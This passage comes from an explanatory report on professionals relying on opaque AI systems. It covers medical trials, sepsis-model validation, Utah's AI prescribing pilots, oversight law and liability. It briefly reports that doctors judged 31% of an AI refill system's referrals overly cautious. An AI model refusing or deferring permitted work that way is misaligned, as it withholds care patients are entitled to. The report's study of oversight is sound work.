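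The conditions are demanding, and Karnatak and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. They also expect the user's grounds for relying on a system to come mainly from what the system provides. But a law firm might get equally good grounds by checking 500 of a tool's answers and finding that it is dependable on contract law but not on tax. Its lawyers would then know when to be careful, even if the tool never marked an answer as uncertain.

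### Practical judgement

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, focus on the person who decides whether to use the system. Their main example is military, but they think the argument also applies to medicine. They start from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule settles it. An experienced officer may notice that an enemy soldier is bathing, and hesitate to attack although the law allows it. Wood and Rebera think people can apply the same ability to an opaque system. An operator can get to know it much as a handler gets to know a dog, by learning the signs that it is nearing its limits.

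They also treat judgement as a resource that runs down with tiredness and stress. An officer who makes every decision herself may have too little left for the ones that matter most. By default, she should not use an opaque system, but she should consider one if she expects her judgement would otherwise run out before she finished and more predictable software or other people can't take over enough of the work.

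In one example, a commander watches an enemy mobilise. She can handle the present threats, but not a second front. Her staff and superiors are just as stretched, and her conventional software can't take on enough of the work. She might let an opaque system analyse surveillance data, or allow it to shoot down incoming missiles and drones but nothing else. She can't settle this choice with a rulebook, because it depends on an honest assessment of her own limits.

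Some people are bad at assessing their limits, and Wood and Rebera reply that superiors should decide for them whether to delegate. Delegating could also erode people's skills, but Wood and Rebera answer that those who delegate only when necessary will keep practising. They argue that an officer who has delegated properly should end the day with her capacity for judgement nearly used up, since otherwise she could have done more of the work herself. They admit that this doesn't protect a skill if the tasks that need it are always delegated first.

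That standard seems too strict. A commander who plans to use up her judgement by the end of the day will have none left for an emergency at midnight, and as she tires she becomes less able to tell how tired she is. Fixed limits on working hours might protect her better than self-knowledge. Wood and Rebera accept that rules can serve as a check on intuition.

Getting to know a system also requires feedback. An officer sees within seconds whether an interceptor hit a missile, but radiologists and bail judges often never find out whether the system was right. They may feel they know a system well when they have had little chance to.

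Wood and Rebera argue that machines can't match this kind of judgement, partly because nobody can write it down as rules. That reason is weak when applied to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. But their advice about when to delegate doesn't depend on it. Even if a system could notice everything an officer would, someone would still have to decide whether to use it and answer for that decision.

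### The surgeon and the aneurysm

The surgeon first needs to find out which outcome the model's better record is based on. Suppose its developers trained it to keep as many patients as possible alive after one year. Suppose also that 8% of patients like this man die of a burst aneurysm each year without surgery, and that surgery kills 10% immediately but permanently removes the danger for the rest. These invented figures leave out all other causes of death.

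| | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients who have surgery | 90 | 90 |
| 100 patients who do not | 92 | 66 |

The model's recommendation against surgery would be correct by the standard its developers chose, and its record by that standard could be excellent. But a man who hopes to live for five more years should have the operation. The surgeon can discover this mismatch by asking the developers what they trained the model to achieve. They can tell her that even though they can't explain how it reached this recommendation.

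If the model is optimised for the right goal and has done better than the surgeon on similar patients, including those for whom its recommendation differed from hers, London's argument and reliabilism both favour following it. Her confidence in her own plan isn't a good reason to override the model. She would be unwise to ignore a senior colleague with the same record who advised against operating but couldn't explain why.

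She would ask that colleague questions, though, and she can do something similar with the model. If she enters the same patient's details but with healthy lungs, and the recommendation changes, she has a reason to test his lungs before she decides. Using the model this way is close to the role Buijsman recommends for AI, because she could then use the test result to explain her decision. It also gives her something to learn from, which Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu value.

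Wood and Rebera's position is harder to apply. They allow an exception to their default for a system that clearly improves results, which would favour using the model. But in their reply about lost skills, they say that people should delegate only if their judgement would otherwise run out. A surgeon with a free afternoon and one patient to think about doesn't meet that condition. The exception is the better guide here, because ignoring a more accurate opinion to stay in practice would put the patient at risk. If she wants to protect her skills, she can write down her own plan before she looks at the model's.

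If the tests reveal nothing and she still disagrees, she has grounds to believe the model, but not to present its recommendation as though she understood it. She can tell the patient what she would have done, what the model recommends, how often each has been right about patients like him, and that nobody can say why the model reached its conclusion. He can weigh the record as a reason in its own right. He can't check it against the facts of his own case, but he can ask for another opinion, or decide that he would rather risk the operation than live with the aneurysm. If the aneurysm has started to leak and he is unconscious, she has to choose for him, and a proven record in emergencies like his would be her best guide.

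A patient's consent helps justify relying on a model that nobody can explain. But a defendant awaiting a bail decision can't choose between the judge's opinion and the software's, and a parent under investigation by social workers has no such choice either. When the person affected has no say, an equally good track record does less to justify relying on the model, and the professional has a stronger duty to find reasons she can state and defend.

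## What do institutions require before they hand a judgement to AI, and does human review work?

A good track record can justify relying on an opaque system, but an institution has to decide how much of a record is enough and who will check it. Some institutions wait for a trial before using a system. Some introduce it gradually while professionals check its output. Others require a person to review each output or make the final decision. People required to review a system's output often catch few of its mistakes. They do better when they have enough time, information the system lacks, the skill to judge the case themselves and the authority to reject the system's output.

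### A trial of AI in Swedish breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas, but a radiologist always decided whether to call a woman back.

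About 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. A programme that counted only the cancers it found could look better by finding many slow-growing ones while still missing the dangerous ones. The detection figures below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the rest from Gommers and colleagues.

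| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the standard rate. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI therefore passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

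Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers occurred per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may never have caused any, while others may have become dangerous later. The European position paper favours the second explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because they should find fewer cancers if AI screening had simply found them earlier.

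MASAI is strong evidence because it compared two complete ways of working. If the software had made radiologists careless, the harm would have shown up in the results. The comparison also didn't require anyone to know why a mammogram scored 10. But the trial took place in one country with one AI product, and it tested removing only the second reader. A German study of 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI, at 6.7 per 1,000 compared with 5.7 without it, though it did not assign women at random.

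### A sepsis model that hospitals used before outside tests

Hospitals have also adopted AI based on the developer's own figures. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, offered its customers a model that predicts sepsis. More than half of American hospitals use it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

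In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the university tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The model raised alerts on 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were right. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

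Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. Billing codes are a poor record of when patients became ill, which a hospital needs to know if it wants to treat them sooner.

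A model can also score well by detecting what doctors already suspect. Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The Epic model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Ordering the culture is a sign that a doctor is already worried, so the later scores gave doctors little new information.

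Epic has since revised the model, and these figures describe the older version. A separate study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, so a test at one hospital would not have shown how well it worked at the others. Each hospital could have recorded the model's alerts for a few months without showing them to anyone, then compared them with what happened to the patients.

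### Releasing a system in stages

Utah is collecting evidence about an AI system while patients use it. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a private company, began a pilot there in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The company says no other American state has authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system can prescribe only a short list of creams and gels, and it must refuse or refer anyone who is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne.

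The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describe three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, and for at least four weeks, two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out.
2. For up to 500 patients, and for at least eight weeks, the system issues prescriptions itself. A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
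3. After that, a doctor reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a person.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives shorter review intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The monthly sampling figure comes from the state.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events. A serious adverse event at any stage returns the pilot to full review by doctors. The state's 12-month contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), states that it is not an endorsement.

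These thresholds can detect common problems but not rare ones. If a treatment seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the first 100 was harmed. A first stage with no serious harm therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. Utah can accept this for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but the same schedule would be reckless for blood thinners. The third stage is even weaker, because if one prescription in 200 were badly wrong and the doctor checked 100 a month, she would see none of the bad ones in about 60% of months. The state would then have to rely on patients to report problems.

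Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure, because doctors who see the AI's choice first may accept it too easily. In a stricter test, doctors would prescribe before seeing the AI's choice.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how the measure works. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The company's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second doctor reviewed the other 9% and sided with the AI in about two thirds of them, which raised the figure to 97%. But because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases, this review could only raise the figure, even though the second doctor might have objected to some of the renewals that the first had approved.

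In some cases, the AI declined to renew a prescription and referred the patient to a doctor. Doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious, and the company said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would save doctors' time, but the existing results would be weaker evidence about the adjusted system.

Utah has tightened its Doctronic pilot under outside pressure. The state's Medical Licensing Board said it learned of the pilot only after the launch, and in April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, but it set up a joint working group with the board and changed the rule for lighter review. To qualify, Doctronic now needs 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines rather than 250 in total, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another.

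### Decisions that rules reserve for people

Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones. In ASCO AI in Oncology's report, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

How US law regulates medical software depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software from regulation as a device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional and must not analyse medical images. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them. Nolla's system seems unlikely to qualify, because it analyses images of faces and prescribes directly to patients.

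American law allows software that fails this test but requires the FDA to review it, since the clinician could not do so alone. Software that reads chest scans goes through this review. The test is harder to apply to a language model that writes out reasons for its advice, because those reasons may not be what produced the advice. A doctor could still verify the advice if the model cited a guideline that she could open and compare with the patient's record.

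Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for instance from a camera image, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

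The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't rule out opaque systems, because an overseer can learn a system's limits from test results without knowing how it works. The article is weaker in its duty concerning automation bias. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

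Courts distinguish more firmly between preparing a decision and making it. In England and Wales, the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) allows judges to use AI to summarise text or draft emails but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. It holds them personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. In India, the High Court of Kerala's *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary* (2025) forbids the judges it covers to use AI to reach findings or judgments, and requires courts to record each use of an AI tool.

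A record of this kind makes the rule easier to enforce. English judges generally don't have to describe their preparatory work, so a litigant may never learn that a judge read an AI summary instead of the full bundle of documents. The summary could affect the outcome by leaving out a fact, even if the judge wrote every word of the judgment.

Banking supervisors focus on models rather than individual decisions. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, expects models to be validated by staff who did not build them. It also expects banks to consider how hard a model is to explain when they decide how closely to examine it. American supervisors similarly called for "effective challenge" in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. Under either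 approach, software can refuse a loan without anyone reading the application, provided someone has tested how it treats applicants in general.

The American military also leaves room for automatic decisions. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some operator-supervised defensive systems that intercept fast attacks are exempt from the senior review. The operator may have only seconds to stop such a system, so people exercise most of their judgement beforehand, when they decide where to deploy it and what it may shoot at.

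### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some banned decisions made solely by algorithms, some emphasised that staff could overrule an algorithm, and others asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. His argument runs roughly as follows:

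1. Governments defend risky algorithms on the ground that a person can correct their mistakes.
2. Research shows that people often can't do this. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse.
3. Oversight therefore doesn't provide the protection that policies attribute to it.
4. It still makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, and it shifts blame to front-line staff.

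On this view, an ineffective reviewer lets an agency keep using an algorithm that it might otherwise have had to fix or give up. Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that its proposed form of oversight works, and then publish this evidence and obtain democratic approval.

The second step is stronger in some settings than in others. Most of the bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode the risk score, but the hotline workers in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than right ones. A reviewer can also stop an absurd result, such as a bill for a patient who died last year, even if she is no help in subtler cases. These exceptions are consistent with Green's proposal that agencies find out which kind of case they have.

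Trials can produce this kind of evidence, as MASAI did by measuring the results of a particular division of work between radiologists and software. Agencies would find it harder to test oversight of child welfare scores or bail decisions, because they may never learn the right answer. They could at least insert cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

### How many mistakes a reviewer may add

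A reviewer changes some right outputs as well as wrong ones, and this matters more when the system is more accurate. Suppose a system gets 950 of every 1,000 cases right. The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 mistakes but also overturns 38 (4%) of the right answers. The number of right answers falls from 950 to 932, so the review adds 18 mistakes overall.

If all mistakes are equally serious, review improves accuracy only when:

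share of right answers overturned < share of mistakes corrected × (mistakes ÷ right answers)

Here the limit is 0.4 × 50/950, or about 2.1%. If the system improves to 990 right answers in 1,000 and the reviewer still corrects 40% of the mistakes, the limit drops to about 0.4%. She would then have to correct four of the ten wrong answers while changing no more than four of the 990 right ones.

An institution can make this easier by allowing overrides in only one direction. If a reviewer can approve insurance claims that the software rejected but can't reject claims that it approved, a mistaken override costs the insurer money but doesn't deprive a patient of treatment. The institution can also review fewer cases and spend longer on each. Two minutes on each of 1,000 cases takes about 33 hours, which is enough time to spend 20 minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful. MASAI used a similar approach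 when it kept the second radiologist for the mammograms with the highest scores. This works only if the score identifies the doubtful cases, because the second reader never sees a mistake in a case that the score marks as clear.

Reviewers may not realise they are missing mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself. Its work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any warning. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the work was sound. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

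*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts among experienced software developers, who may assume that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Developers can at least run the code to see whether it fails, whereas a doctor reviewing a treatment plan has fewer ways to check.

### "Agentic loafing"

Institutions can encourage weak review even when professionals mean to be careful. *Agentic Loafing* (Issa, Petani and Glavas, 2026) uses its title as a term for clinicians' deliberate but unexamined delegation of decisions to AI, and traces the behaviour to three pressures. Targets reward clinicians for speed, so checking looks inefficient. Developers, hospitals and clinicians share responsibility, so each can blame another. A numerical score also seems more objective than an opinion, which gives clinicians an excuse to accept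 the score.

Issa and colleagues argue that these pressures reverse the usual logic of delegation. Managers normally delegate to people who share their aims and whom they can monitor and punish. AI meets none of these conditions, yet clinicians delegate to it more readily because they can blame it for bad results and take credit for good ones. Issa and colleagues call the outcome "risk evaporation", meaning that nobody is held accountable for the decision.

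The evidence for this is thin. The researchers analysed 11 podcast episodes and eight white papers, and did not observe clinicians or measure decisions. Their sources show that experts worry about these pressures, but not how often clinicians give in to them. One white paper describes the opposite danger, that clinicians absorb the blame for developers' mistakes.

The paper also proposes a risk score from 0 to 5 for hospital units, the average of three measurements: how quickly clinicians approve the AI's recommendations, how often a named person is responsible for the decision, and how much more often clinicians accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. A bigger gap between those two acceptance rates raises the score.

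That last measure could penalise good judgement. If recommendations with over 90% confidence are right more often than those below 70%, clinicians should accept them more often. A unit that accepted both equally often would get the best score despite ignoring useful information. Quick approval is also ambiguous, since a doctor may need only a few seconds to confirm an obvious result. Hospitals would need to compare each measurement with actual mistakes before using the score to judge anyone.

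The log the paper suggests is more practical. For each decision, the hospital would record the AI's recommendation and confidence, along with the clinician's name and decision. Each month it would audit a random 5% of these decisions, without punishing anyone. The log would be more useful if it also recorded the clinician's judgement before she saw the recommendation, since agreeing with the AI doesn't show that she judged the case herself.

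### Doctors' skills after they start using AI

A professional can review an AI system only if she can recognise its mistakes without its help, and regular use may weaken that ability. In an industry survey cited by the Association of American Medical Colleges, nearly 75% of clinicians said they worry about losing skills.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After introducing the AI, the centres used it for only some examinations.

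| | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors had become less attentive or less skilled because they were used to the AI's help.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed between the two periods. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients were also different people, and the researchers could adjust for only some of the differences between them, such as age and sex.

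The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because doctors in the Polish study found fewer adenomas with AI than they had before it was introduced, even though randomised trials suggest AI should help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, counts colonoscopy among the areas where that trial evidence is strongest. Either the doctors' own performance had dropped enough to cancel out the benefit, or a heavier workload or a different mix of patients had lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI. If workload or patient mix was responsible, loss of skill would explain only part of the 6-point drop.

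Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may have been as capable as before but less watchful, because they had come to expect the AI to highlight anything that was there. If so, they might recover as soon as they know that the AI is off and that someone will check their results, whereas doctors who have lost skill need practice.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres first and testing doctors at all centres on the same recorded examinations. Until then, hospitals have reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but not to assume that every doctor who uses AI is losing 6 points. MASAI doesn't answer the question for breast screening, because it measured how radiologists performed with AI, not how they would perform if it were taken away.

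### What a reviewer needs

An institution can measure how long its reviewers spend on each case. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that a computer system had selected for refusal. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payments for routine procedures. The software was fairly simple, but no reviewer could read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, whatever kind of system had selected it. A quick review may be adequate for an easy case, so an institution should look at the time spent on decisions that turned out to be wrong.

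A reviewer needs independent information, which means either knowing something the system doesn't, as the Allegheny hotline workers often did, or looking at the evidence before seeing the system's answer. A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary written by the same system has nothing to compare them with. Reviewers need more information as systems become more capable. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* points out that when an agent orders tests or contacts patients itself, the clinician needs to know what it has already done and what it will do next, as well as what it recommends.

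**Retained skill.** Reviewers can keep in practice by handling a random share of cases without AI, and the institution can use those cases to track their performance. It can also insert known mistakes to test whether reviewers catch them. Airport security software already does this by adding images of weapons to x-rays of real luggage, then showing the screener whether she caught them. A hospital could do the same with old scans whose outcome it knows, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on the result. Radiologists would then get quick feedback, which they rarely get from patients, and would see errors often enough to keep expecting them.

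**Reviewers need the authority to refuse.** The German loan officers could not change the software's decision, so reading its reasons more carefully would have helped no one. Formal authority is not enough if it is hard to use. A hotline worker who needs a supervisor's signature to override a score, but not to follow it, has a reason to follow it when she is busy. An institution could require a short written reason for both choices, and check whether staff who override the system get worse appraisals for it. It also needs someone who can act on what reviewers find. If radiologists keep dismissing false alarms caused by skin folds and nobody tells the supplier, the system will keep producing them.

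## Who is held responsible when a judgement made with AI is wrong?

Responsibility usually falls on the professional who made or signed the judgement, even when the AI system caused most of the error. Courts fine lawyers who file invented citations, and a patient with a missed diagnosis usually sues the doctor or hospital. The developers and managers who shaped the decision are harder to hold responsible, because the injured person often can't tell what the developer or manager did wrong. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will make it easier to claim compensation from developers, mainly for physical harm.

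Suppose again that the radiologist accepted the false alert and a surgeon put a drain into a healthy chest. People could ask whether the radiologist deserves blame, which is a question of moral responsibility. Her regulator could ask whether she is fit to practise, and could restrict her licence. A court could decide who is liable to compensate the patient. The hospital's board would have to explain why it bought the software and what it will change. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, similarly separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight.

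The answer can depend on whether being responsible means paying compensation, deserving blame or facing discipline. A hospital may have to pay for an injury that nobody deserves blame for, and a court may discipline a lawyer over a fake citation even if her opponent spotted it in time to avoid any harm.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody may be responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

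1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee how it will behave.
2. The manufacturer and operator of an ordinary machine can usually do both.
3. A machine that learns behaves in ways that neither of them can predict, even in principle.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
5. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

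The third step depends on how precisely someone has to foresee a harm to be responsible for it. If the hospital's own tests produced 49 false alarms in 980 healthy scans, its managers knew that false alarms would happen and roughly how often, even though nobody could have predicted that the software would mistake this patient's skin fold for a collapsed lung. Similarly, a driver who speeds through a town is responsible for the person he hits, although he could not have predicted whom he would hit. The argument that nobody could foresee the harm is stronger for machines that keep learning while in use, because their past tests are a less reliable guide to how they will behave next.

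In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) reply to the first half of the argument, about control. They say that whatever a system seems to decide reflects objectives, limits and permissions that people chose. In the radiologist's case, someone at the company selected the training scans, someone set the alert threshold, and a hospital committee bought the software and decided who would see its alerts. Calling the system "autonomous" hides these choices. Each of these people can reasonably be held accountable for their part.

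But someone can have to answer for a choice without deserving blame for it. Suppose the developer tested the software thoroughly, the hospital tested it again on its own patients, and the radiologist studied the scan and reasonably agreed with the alert. The patient still has a hole in his chest, though nobody did anything wrong. Matthias's gap is real in a case like this, but medicine has always had such cases, such as when a well-tested drug causes a rare reaction. The patient can still receive compensation if the law doesn't require fault.

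A more common difficulty is that many people each contributed a little to the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the more complex a system of people and machines is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible. People are still responsible in these cases, but an outsider may be unable to tell which ones.

### The moral crumple zone

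When responsibility is hard to trace, people tend to blame whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, despite having had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with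 a clogged pipe and cut corners on valve tests.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

Some doctors expect to be held responsible if they rely on an AI that is wrong. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* quotes a psychiatrist who thought that if a patient died after a psychiatrist trusted a machine's assessment, the psychiatrist would still be at fault, because doctors have to oversee the system.

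Whether that is unfair depends on whether the doctor had the time, information and authority to prevent the mistake. A breast radiologist who has under three minutes per patient, and whose software gives no reasons, has limited power to catch its mistakes. If her hospital set that pace and then blames her for a miss, she is a moral crumple zone. A lawyer who cites a fake case in a filing without trying to open it is not, because she had full control over whether to check.

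### A malpractice claim in four cells

Malpractice law applies a version of this test to doctors. In both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). American courts traditionally judged a breach by what other doctors normally do, but some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. Under both standards, a doctor can be wrong without being in breach, but agreement with an AI system is not a defence in itself.

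In a hypothetical case, a man arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. A drug that dissolves clots could save part of his brain if a clot caused the stroke, but it could kill him if he is bleeding. A radiologist reads his brain scan with software that flags possible bleeding.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor follows it** | The reading is correct and causes no injury, so he has no claim over it. | He may be injured. The court asks whether a careful radiologist could have made the same mistake on this scan. |
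| **The doctor rejects it** | He may be injured. The court asks whether a careful radiologist could have dismissed the AI's result. | The reading is correct and causes no injury, so he has no claim over it. |

If a radiologist follows a wrong all-clear from the software, her legal position depends mainly on how visible the bleed was on the scan. She had a duty to read the scan herself, so missing an obvious bleed would be a breach whatever the software reported. If the bleed was so faint that most radiologists would have missed it, she probably met the standard of care.

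If a radiologist rejects a correct flag from the software, the legal standard is the same but the evidence against her is stronger, because the patient's lawyer can show the court that the software marked the bleed and she dismissed it. She needs to explain why, and a note made at the time would help. It might say that the bright spot was a calcium deposit, which can look like blood, and that it was there on last year's scan.

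Courts see only some of the outcomes in this table. If she correctly rejects 50 false flags and wrongly rejects one flag for a real bleed, only the missed bleed is likely to reach a jury.

Malpractice law has traditionally favoured standard care. A doctor who follows an AI system's advice to give an unusual dose could therefore be held liable if the patient is harmed, while one who ignores the advice and gives the usual dose seems safe from liability even if the AI was right. Some legal scholars feared that this would stop doctors from using AI to tailor treatment to individual patients.

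### What mock jurors thought

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested that fear on 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed the study's checks. Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, rather than delivering a verdict. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

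Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new groups in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts often leave the decision to a jury. The table gives the average ratings.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
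|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

Unsurprisingly, all four groups thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it, since a doctor who rejected it gave five times the usual dose. When the AI advised a nonstandard dose, a doctor who rejected the advice gave the standard dose. That should have protected her, but she was rated no better than a doctor who accepted the advice, and slightly worse in the 2020 experiment.

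The treatment the doctor chose always did harm, so she had either followed bad advice from the AI or rejected good advice. The ratings therefore compare the two cases in the malpractice table that lead to lawsuits. People were at least as forgiving of a doctor who followed bad advice as of one who rejected good advice.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as mock jurors. They read about two patients suing a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often such software is wrong.

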